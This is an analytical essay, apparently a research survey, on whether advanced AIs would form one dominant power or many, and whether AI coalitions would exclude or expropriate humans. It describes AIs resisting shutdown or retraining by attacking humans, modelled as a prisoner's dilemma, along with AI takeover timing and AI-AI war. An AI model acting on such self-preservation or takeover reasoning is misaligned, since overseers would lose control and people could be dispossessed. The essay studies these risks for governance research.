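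Wei Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge their values would have no reason to use law among themselves, so trying to preserve law would probably be futile. This is convincing if all the AIs merge into one. If they merged into several rival blocs, the blocs would still need some way to coexist, but it wouldn't have to protect humans.

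Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that a coalition of AIs would include humans. He points out that the European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world among themselves. He imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who reasons as Hanson does and predicts that the tribe will register as a nation, sign treaties and benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans. That prediction would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects AIs with different designs, owners and instructions to compete furiously and still make deals that exclude humans.

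The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 fits this description. Fourteen states negotiated rules for claiming African territory, and no African government had a seat. The Europeans applied different law to Africans than to one another, so Hanson's condition that the law be the same did not hold.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, interprets the colonial record differently, noting that the British did not confiscate all property in India and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The clearest case Assadi knows of in which total expropriation served the conquerors' interests is Tasmania, where the two societies shared no legal system and the British found no authorities to negotiate with. AIs, by contrast, may enter human society gradually and work under human law for years. Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better at coordinating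 than he is.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States, they had taken up more intensive farming as Jefferson's policy encouraged, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The government removed them to Oklahoma anyway, and thousands died. Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even for the Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were expensive. If so, a shared legal system can give the strong a good reason to respect the property of the weak, but the strong may still ignore that reason. Superintelligences might make fewer such mistakes, but they would also be better at spotting cases where taking others' property would benefit them.

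### Interests that cross the line

The AIs might not all be on one side, because they may want very different things. An AI that tried to seize power would threaten other AIs as well as humans, and AIs doing well under existing arrangements would have reason to resist it. Assadi asks why the world should split into AIs and humans when it could split into rival coalitions that each contain both. He thinks the most likely reason for the first kind of split is that humans treat AIs as property, since slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

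Some AIs may also be loyal to a particular company, government or person. Salib and Goldstein (2026) observe in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if two rival groups each aligned an AI to their own narrow interests, the AIs would inherit the rivalry. The AIs might still strike a deal, but it would have to satisfy the people they served. Such a coalition would include some humans but not necessarily the rest. For example, AIs loyal to two governments could agree to divide everyone else's property. A mixed alliance can also end once the stronger partner no longer needs the weaker one, as happened to the Tlaxcalans after they allied with the Spanish.

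Assadi's main argument is that robbing humans would set a dangerous precedent, because an AI with savings would fear that "he may be next". The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take all the private and state property in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because people would no longer trust that their own property was safe, and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by about 80%, though a civil war was partly to blame.

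In AXRP's *48* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could protect everyone who still produces something and cut off everyone who doesn't. Useful AIs would then have nothing to fear from the expropriation of useless humans. Assadi answers by describing three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The first generation may be useful today, but it will one day be obsolete and living on its savings, and a rule that the useless lose everything would then apply to it.

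This reply works only if AIs expect to fall behind. Assadi considers whether upgrades could keep them useful instead, and asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answers that software is easier to inspect and modify than a brain. That seems right for biological humans, but it wouldn't apply to people who had become software.

### When exclusion pays

Suppose two equally strong AIs own 40 units of wealth each and humans own 20. If the AIs attack the humans, the fighting destroys half of the humans' wealth and the AIs split the rest. But the attack breaks the rules that protected the AIs from each other. If they then fight, the war destroys 20% of the remaining wealth, and each AI has an even chance of taking all that is left.

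| What the AIs do | Expected wealth of each AI |
|---|---|
| Leave the humans alone | 40 |
| Rob the humans, then stay at peace | 45 |
| Rob the humans, then fight each other | 36 |

Robbing the humans gains each AI 5 if peace holds and loses it 4 if a fight follows, so the AIs benefit on average only if the chance of a fight is below 56%. If trade with humans is worth 2 to each AI, that chance must be below 33%. If trade is worth more than 5, the AIs do better by not robbing the humans, whatever the chance of a fight.

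Whether AIs would exclude humans depends on whether they can avoid fighting each other without the rules that protect humans. AIs that can merge with each other or verify each other's promises have almost no risk of a later fight, so they gain by excluding humans unless trade with humans is valuable. If AIs depend on courts, contracts and habits of respecting property, excluding humans creates a serious risk that they will later fight each other.

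Humans are safer in this example if they own less. If they own 2 units and each AI owns 49, each AI gains only half a unit by robbing them, so even a 6% chance of a later fight would deter the robbery. But stealing so little might also alarm the AIs less.

When there are several AIs, the fear of being robbed next can protect them from each other without protecting humans. Suppose three AIs have strengths of 6, 8 and 10, and humans have a strength of 1. Any group can rob everyone else if it is stronger than the rest combined, and nobody can make a binding promise. If only two AIs were left, the stronger would rob the weaker, so the weaker AI in any pair would refuse to help rob the third. The three AIs know this makes them safe from each other, so they can all join in robbing the humans.

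If humans had a strength of 3, they could replace the weakest AI as a counterweight to the other two, and their exclusion would no longer be certain. The result could also change if the AIs expected to weaken. An AI whose strength was going to fall from 6 to 1 would end up in the humans' current position, so it would want a rule that protected the weak. Assadi makes this point about the A AIs. Their interest in such a rule helps humans only if enough of the AIs expect to decline and they can't agree on a rule that protects retired AIs but not people.

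AIs might well agree on a legal system that excludes humans. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's list, one participant suggested that AIs could spend eight years in a human economy and then negotiate a new legal system to take effect once the humans were dead. Another replied that established laws are hard to change even when many would prefer different ones. This change would require all the AIs to trust the new system before anyone had used it, so it would be easier for a few AIs that can make binding commitments than for millions that can't.

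### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs a stake in the existing rules by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They concentrate on AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which would run a real risk in attacking humans. At present, such an AI would be its owner's property. The owner would want to shut down or retrain an AI with the wrong aims, and the AI would want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans':

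| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this game, an attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or changing its goals. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and receive payoffs of 1,000. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

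Giving AIs a right not to be deleted could produce peace, but a fragile one. Suppose that under this right an AI that obeys gets 1,500 while humans exploit it for 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount could give both sides more than they get from these alternatives. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that costs them money.

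Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts because both sides gain from them. A court can enforce a promise to supply computing time in exchange for a vaccine, though it could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, so giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend peace. Humans would be parties to many small agreements and would not need to read the AIs' code to make them.

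More trades can make up for caring less about the future only up to a point. Salib and Goldstein say that players who cared less would generally just need more trades, but if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 prize for attacking. The choice depends on how much trade is worth each year compared with the prize. A party that discounts the future by 5% a year would have to earn about 250 a year from trade to give up 5,000 now.

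So humans need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that a party that is worse at everything can still have a comparative advantage in a task, meaning that it gives up less than others do by performing it. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour would give up $500 by spending half an hour on her own tax return, so she does better to pay an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its computers if doing that work would take scarce chips away from its search.

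But if the AI lacks energy, which humans also need to live, it would do better to take the power stations and let the humans starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after lorries became common, but their work no longer paid for their feed.

Assadi's version depends on AIs needing the same property system as humans. It doesn't depend on human labour, because humans could live entirely on rents and dividends. It is therefore stronger when humans are obsolete, but weaker when AIs can coordinate without that system. The two proposals could support each other for a while, since trade would give AIs time to accumulate savings that they would want the law to protect.

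In the online discussion *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asks whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply again appeals to comparative advantage, and to the shift of spending towards whatever remains slow to produce. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufacturing's share of the economy shrank. If AIs make most goods very cheap, work that only humans can do might take a larger share. This would help humans only if such work existed and AIs couldn't find a cheap substitute for it.

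Companies may also have little reason to build AIs that keep their own earnings, a problem Filan and Salib discuss in episode 44 of AXRP (2025). Assadi argues that this gives companies a commercial reason to work on alignment, because to recover the cost of training, a company would have to build an AI that wanted to repay it. However, an AI could want to repay its maker without caring about anyone else.

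A more serious objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the war. But they concede that humans might have won the earlier war and would lose the later one. If humans expect to lose a later war, they have a reason to attack early, as the declining state did in the canal dispute.

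Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons, could not improve themselves without human oversight, and would have to disclose how they used their computing power. Humans could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power, which would harm AIs much more than humans. These measures require human institutions that can still detect violations and carry out threats.

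The model also treats all AIs as a single player, so it can't show whether they would form a coalition. Salib and Goldstein think this assumption may be realistic for the first AGI, whose copies might share a goal and act together. But they would deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, because they fear that many copies that can easily coordinate might no longer gain enough from contracts with humans to keep the peace.

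## One dominant power or many

If rival AIs might agree to divide up what humans own, a world with a single supreme power could be safer, provided that power treated people well. The main reason to want such a singleton, according to Bostrom, is that it could end arms races, space races and harmful selection. A company or state that gained a decisive technological lead might also keep most of the benefits, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could share them more equally.

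The main danger of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when a single state fails today. People can emigrate, neighbours can invade or overtake it, foreign inventions filter in, and reformers can point to a better-run country. In East Germany, for example, around three million people had left for the West by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them, and many who stayed could still watch West German television. If East Germany had covered the whole world, there would have been no West to flee to or to watch. The Cato Institute likewise objects to world government because people harmed by its policies could not leave.

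In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) models how much the freedom to leave might be worth. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year when nobody taxes them, and a tax of any percentage cuts their output by the same percentage. A superintelligence with no rivals would collect the most by taxing them at 50%. People would then produce 50 and keep 25. If they could move to a rival that took only 10%, they would produce 90 and keep 81, so the first superintelligence would have to lower its tax or lose them.

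Even without rivals, a patient superintelligence wouldn't take everything. If seizing 100 now left it nothing to take later, it would collect more by taking 25 a year for five years. Thompson adds that a superintelligence with no long-term interest in people might still pay them in advance for goods, because it can't steal what they haven't made yet. People do worse in each of these cases than in the one before, but they survive in all of them. But these incentives, like Salib and Goldstein's contracts, protect people only while their output is worth more to the superintelligence than the land and energy they use.

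### Rule without end

A bad singleton might not last. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after twelve years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less extreme after Stalin and Mao died. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. Rulers need successors who believe in the system, but to keep up with freer countries, they have to expose those successors to outside influences that weaken their belief. A totalitarian world government wouldn't have this problem, because there would be no freer countries to keep up with.

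Caplan later estimated a 5% chance that such a government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. In the same post on Econlib (2008), he warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses the obstacles to such a regime, which would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

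AI could remove several of these obstacles, including the one Caplan relied on most. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed set of values for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They could preserve those values digitally, as Assadi suggested AIs might do with their own. AIs would do all the work, so no new generation of officials would have to be persuaded. If an AI's values might have shifted with experience, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original and ask for its judgment, or take a majority vote among several copies. If each of five copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be less than 1%. A vote wouldn't help if the same experience had changed all the copies.

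An institution with unchallenged military and economic power would also have the resources to watch everyone who might build a weapon or a rival. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the main things that could still end it are aliens and the exhaustion of usable resources. The argument is only about what is feasible, and it assumes that someone solves the alignment problem. The same methods could preserve democracy or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies, which would give people somewhere to move and examples to learn from, but a bad one could abolish them.

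### Attack, lag and defence

People may not get to choose between one power and many. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model what might decide the matter. They imagine that one power-seeking AGI appears first and another follows. The first prepares an attack that will permanently disempower the second unless the second has finished its defence. Four lengths of time matter:

- the takeoff time *T*, which each AGI needs before it can prepare an attack or a defence
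- the lag *L* between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's
- the attack time *A*
- the defence time *D*

The first AGI can attack at time *T* + *A*, and the second can be ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The takeoff time appears in both and cancels out, so one power prevails whenever

A < L + D.

If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 60, the attack comes 57 days before the defence is ready. To survive, the second AGI must prepare its defence faster than the first prepares its attack, by at least the length of the lag.

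Nobody knows these times, but someone might have a view about their order. If the attack time is shorter than either the lag or the defence time, it must be shorter than the two combined. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example of someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take only days:

| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One power |
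| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One power |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One power |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One power |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The probabilities in the first four rows add up to 0.92, so the chance of a single power is at least 0.92. It could be higher, because a 10-day attack still finishes before a 6-day lag plus a 5-day defence, which total 11 days.

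A more exact method gives each of the three times a normal distribution (a bell curve). In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's calculations, taking days as the unit, the lag averages 15 days with a standard deviation of 3, the attack averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and the defence averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack. The standard deviation of that margin is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days, so the chance that the attack comes first is about 0.3%.

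That figure depends on how uncertain the estimates are. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were 10 days instead of 3, the chance of a single power would be 20%. It also depends on how fast AIs work compared with how fast developers catch up. If AIs prepared attacks and defences in half the time, with half the standard deviations, and the lag stayed the same, the chance of a single power would rise from 0.3% to 67%. So faster AIs make a single power more likely unless the lag shrinks too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to be shorter when more developers are competing, and longer if AI improves in unpredictable jumps.

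They also suspect that attacks will take less time than defences. If a program has 100 security flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding one that the defender missed. If the defender fixes 95 of them, an attacker who finds one flaw gets in only 5% of the time, but one who finds ten still gets in 42% of the time. Heavy investment in security can therefore help defenders, as long as attackers don't also invest heavily.

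The simple model assumes that the first AGI always attacks. In a more realistic version, it compares the likely results first. If victory is worth 100 to it, peace 60 and a failed attack 20, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace would, any chance of success would be enough. Retaliation and the loss of trade could therefore keep the peace even when an attack would probably succeed.

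An AGI that doesn't know whether it is first has more reason to defend itself, because another may already be preparing to attack. More rivals also make victory harder. If a leader had a 92% chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 43% chance of beating them all. But the outcomes aren't independent, because a leader far enough ahead to beat its nearest rival would probably beat the rest too.

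In the model, the AGIs can't bargain and governments do nothing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks or even military strikes to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. Such attacks could come before the first AGI exists, and so before the period the model covers. They might keep the world multipolar, but they could also start the kind of war that supporters of a singleton hope to prevent.

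### Are many AIs safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to a single dominant one. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AGI took over, there would be a 10% chance that it was aligned, but if a large population of them survived, about a tenth would be aligned and humanity would have some powerful allies.

If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none is aligned and an 88% chance that at least one is. But one aligned AI among twenty may not be enough, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves write of a "critical mass". The AIs' chances are also unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and train on similar text. In the right-hand column below, there is a one in five chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in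 which case each AI has a 46% chance of being aligned, and otherwise each has a 1% chance. Each AI's overall chance is still 10%.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of 20 | Independent chances | Linked chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 35% |
| 2 | 61% | 21% |
| 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 13% | 20% |
| 5 | 4% | 20% |

If the AIs' alignment is correlated, aligned AIs tend to come in groups. This lowers humanity's chances if one aligned AI is enough, but raises them if humanity needs four or more. If all twenty were identical copies, either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of having enough aligned AIs would be 10% however many were needed, the same as for a single AI.

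Surviving some dangers would require all twenty AIs to be aligned. If any one AI could release a disease that killed everyone, and nobody could stop it, the chance of survival would be practically zero in either column. This is Bostrom's vulnerable world with AIs in place of people, and it is the best reason to prefer a single power.

The other AIs might also exclude the aligned ones. If they did so half the time, the 88% chance would fall to 44%. They would have to exclude the aligned AIs about 89% of the time before twenty independent AIs were no safer than one.

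War could have a larger effect because the risk accumulates over time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of fighting between AIs. If such a war had a 2% chance each year of destroying humanity, the 88% would fall to 12% after a century, and below 10% after about 108 years. With a single AI, humanity takes the gamble only once. Nobody knows the yearly risk, but even a small one matters if many AIs share the world indefinitely.

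A world with many powers is safest when defence is easy, because a few aligned AIs could then protect people from the rest. In the model of attack, lag and defence, easy defence is also what allows several AIs to survive. Worlds that end up with many powers may therefore tend to be those where having many is fairly safe. But an AI may find it much easier to defend its own computers than to protect human bodies.

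### War between aligned AIs

AIs could fight each other even if each did exactly what its maker wanted. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred to surrender completely, yet they came close to fighting one.

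Torges argues that more intelligent leaders would not have guaranteed peace. One difficulty is that there may be several good agreements and no single correct way to choose between them. Suppose two AIs are dividing some territory. One plan is worth 10 to the first AI and 4 to the second, another is worth 6 to each, and if they can't agree, they fight and both get nothing. The first AI learned in training to choose the plan with the largest total, and the second learned to insist on equal shares. Neither will give way, because other AIs would exploit one that accepted any offer. So they go to war, even though both rules are reasonable.

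Different starting beliefs cause similar trouble. One AI may consider its threat credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. If they trained against different opponents, they may still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

The AIs could negotiate about which rule to use, but each rule favours one of them, so they would face the same dispute again. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Torges allows that they might reason their way to a rule both found acceptable, but thinks developers can't count on training to produce AIs that reason that way.

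People from different societies also learn different rules. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42% and 48%, but averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A proposer used to offering 25% might often get nothing in a society where people expected half. Torges cites some evidence that people cooperate less across cultures than within them, but notes that distrust of strangers could also explain this.

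Developers might find this problem easier to solve before they release their AIs, because they don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour them and so have less reason to argue about the choice. They could agree on common training methods or test their AIs against each other. Once every AI used compatible rules, none would gain by switching, so the agreement would need little enforcement. However, if every new AI had to be compatible with those already in use, developers might race to release theirs first and set the standard.

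Alternatively, developers could build one AI together. Torges prefers this because a single AI has nobody to bargain with, but expects a joint project to be harder to organise. The developers would still have to decide how the AI should balance their aims.

Torges gives a good reason to think that aligned AIs could go to war, but not that they probably would. The missile crisis ended in a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. AIs that shared their makers' fear of war would have the same reason to compromise. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had almost two weeks to reach their deal, whereas AIs might act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

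### When many act as one

If two developers built an AI together, it would be hard to say whether one power or two had won. The same is true when AIs merge, because the one AI that remains can serve both sets of aims. *Paths to singleton* describes a scenario in which a weaker AI that controls 30% of a pair's resources surrenders to the stronger one. In return, the stronger AI rewrites its aims so that it will spend up to 30% of their combined resources on what the weaker one wanted. If a war would destroy a tenth of those resources and the stronger AI was certain to win, both would gain from a deal that gave the weaker AI's aims any share between 0 and 10%.

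AIs can also act together while remaining separate. *Paths to singleton* suggests that they might jointly punish anyone who seizes resources by force. With enough joint control, they would form a singleton. Bostrom says a singleton may contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton could even be a superintelligence that provides security while people hardly notice it.

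The number that matters differs for each argument, and a world with millions of AIs could still have only one army and nowhere to flee. The 10% argument depends on how many AIs have independent chances of being aligned, and a thousand copies of one model may count as one. The risk of war depends on how many parties can refuse an agreement and fight. The danger of tyranny depends on how many groups could stop an abuse of power, and on whether people could escape if those groups failed.

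Conversely, a single power may be divided internally. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton, meaning a single power that governs the world, could stay united for long. It would need specialised parts, such as armies, industries and research groups, whose practical interests conflict. Outside enemies normally force such groups to cooperate, but a singleton has none, so its parts would compete for control and sometimes go to war. This is the essay's strongest point, and it is supported by the example of the Afghan parties, which fought each other for control after the Soviet army left.

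The essay's claim that mathematics probably makes stable unity impossible is less convincing. It cites Löb's theorem, among others, as evidence that no reasoning system can fully model itself. But the same theorem allows two FairBots to prove that they will cooperate. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in*, such as consulting fresh copies of an AI, might also keep a singleton together for far longer than any human government. And a singleton wouldn't need to last to be dangerous, because it could kill everyone before its factions split.

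*God Hates Singletons* also argues that people should accept endless competition, because competition produced everything they value and will preserve what is worth keeping. This is a value judgment, and people who want humanity to survive have little reason to share it.

### Where current proposals stand

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the choice as a spectrum. At one end, a single superintelligence under a global authority keeps order by surveillance and force. At the other, many AIs, people and institutions cooperate under shared rules. Most current proposals lie somewhere in between.

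The research organisation Forethought has developed one of the more centralised plans, a joint AI project run by several democracies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could gain such a lead that it became a world government in practice, whether or not anyone intended this. Control of the project would then matter a great deal. A company's board isn't designed to hold political power, and a single government could turn authoritarian, but several governments could restrain one another. The strongest argument for the plan is that if one power is going to prevail anyway, people should divide control of it before it becomes too strong to restrain.

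The same note recommends fixing each country's votes in advance. Otherwise, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It also recommends that the arrangement be temporary, so that people can design a permanent one later with more knowledge and help from AI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founding members. The United States would therefore need at least five of its partners, and the others could not outvote it. Each founding member would also hold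 part of the encrypted AI model, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

These protections would work only if the partners noticed an abuse in time and the AI hadn't already copied itself elsewhere. The plan would also leave China out unless it joined under rules others had written. Forethought proposes offering outsiders a share of the profits and access to AI if they stop building their own advanced models. It acknowledges that bureaucracy could slow the project enough for competitors to catch up, and that more members would make secrets harder to keep.

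Forethought's researchers disagree about centralisation. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers it very unclear whether merging Western efforts would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It adds that merging might not even reduce racing, since China might respond by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, and pausing a project created to beat China would be politically difficult.

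A different kind of agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe systems. A major advantage of this plan is that humanity's future would not depend on one AI or on a balance among many. But the plan needs inspectors and penalties strong enough to stop every state, so it would require something like a singleton for this one technology, while leaving states independent in other matters.

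*Multipolar AI is Underrated* leans towards favouring many powers. Its strongest point is that a world of rivals with nuclear weapons can't move safely to a single power, because the prospect of a takeover could provoke a first strike. It adds that many independent groups are more likely than one organisation to notice that an AI is deceiving them. Its claim that unipolar government has historically been associated with totalitarianism is weaker, since no government has ever ruled the whole world.

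The article suggests building secure systems from many isolated parts, so that someone who breaks into one part gains little. Its model is seL4, a small piece of software that controls what each program on a computer can reach and has been mathematically proven to keep programs isolated. The programs all depend on seL4 to keep them apart. In political terms, this arrangement is closer to Bostrom's unobtrusive singleton than to a world with no supreme power.

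Some proposals try to avoid both domination by one power and the gradual loss of human values through competition. They rely on large coalitions of people and AIs that find, negotiate and enforce agreements much more easily than people do now. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes personal AIs that would constantly search for deals that benefit their owners, and would let others inspect their code to check that they would keep their promises. The best argument for this approach is that cooperation could produce enough to defend the coalition and still leave something for what its members value. But people with little to offer would gain only a little from easier bargaining, and no agreement would protect the coalition from an attacker that could defeat all its members before their defence was ready.
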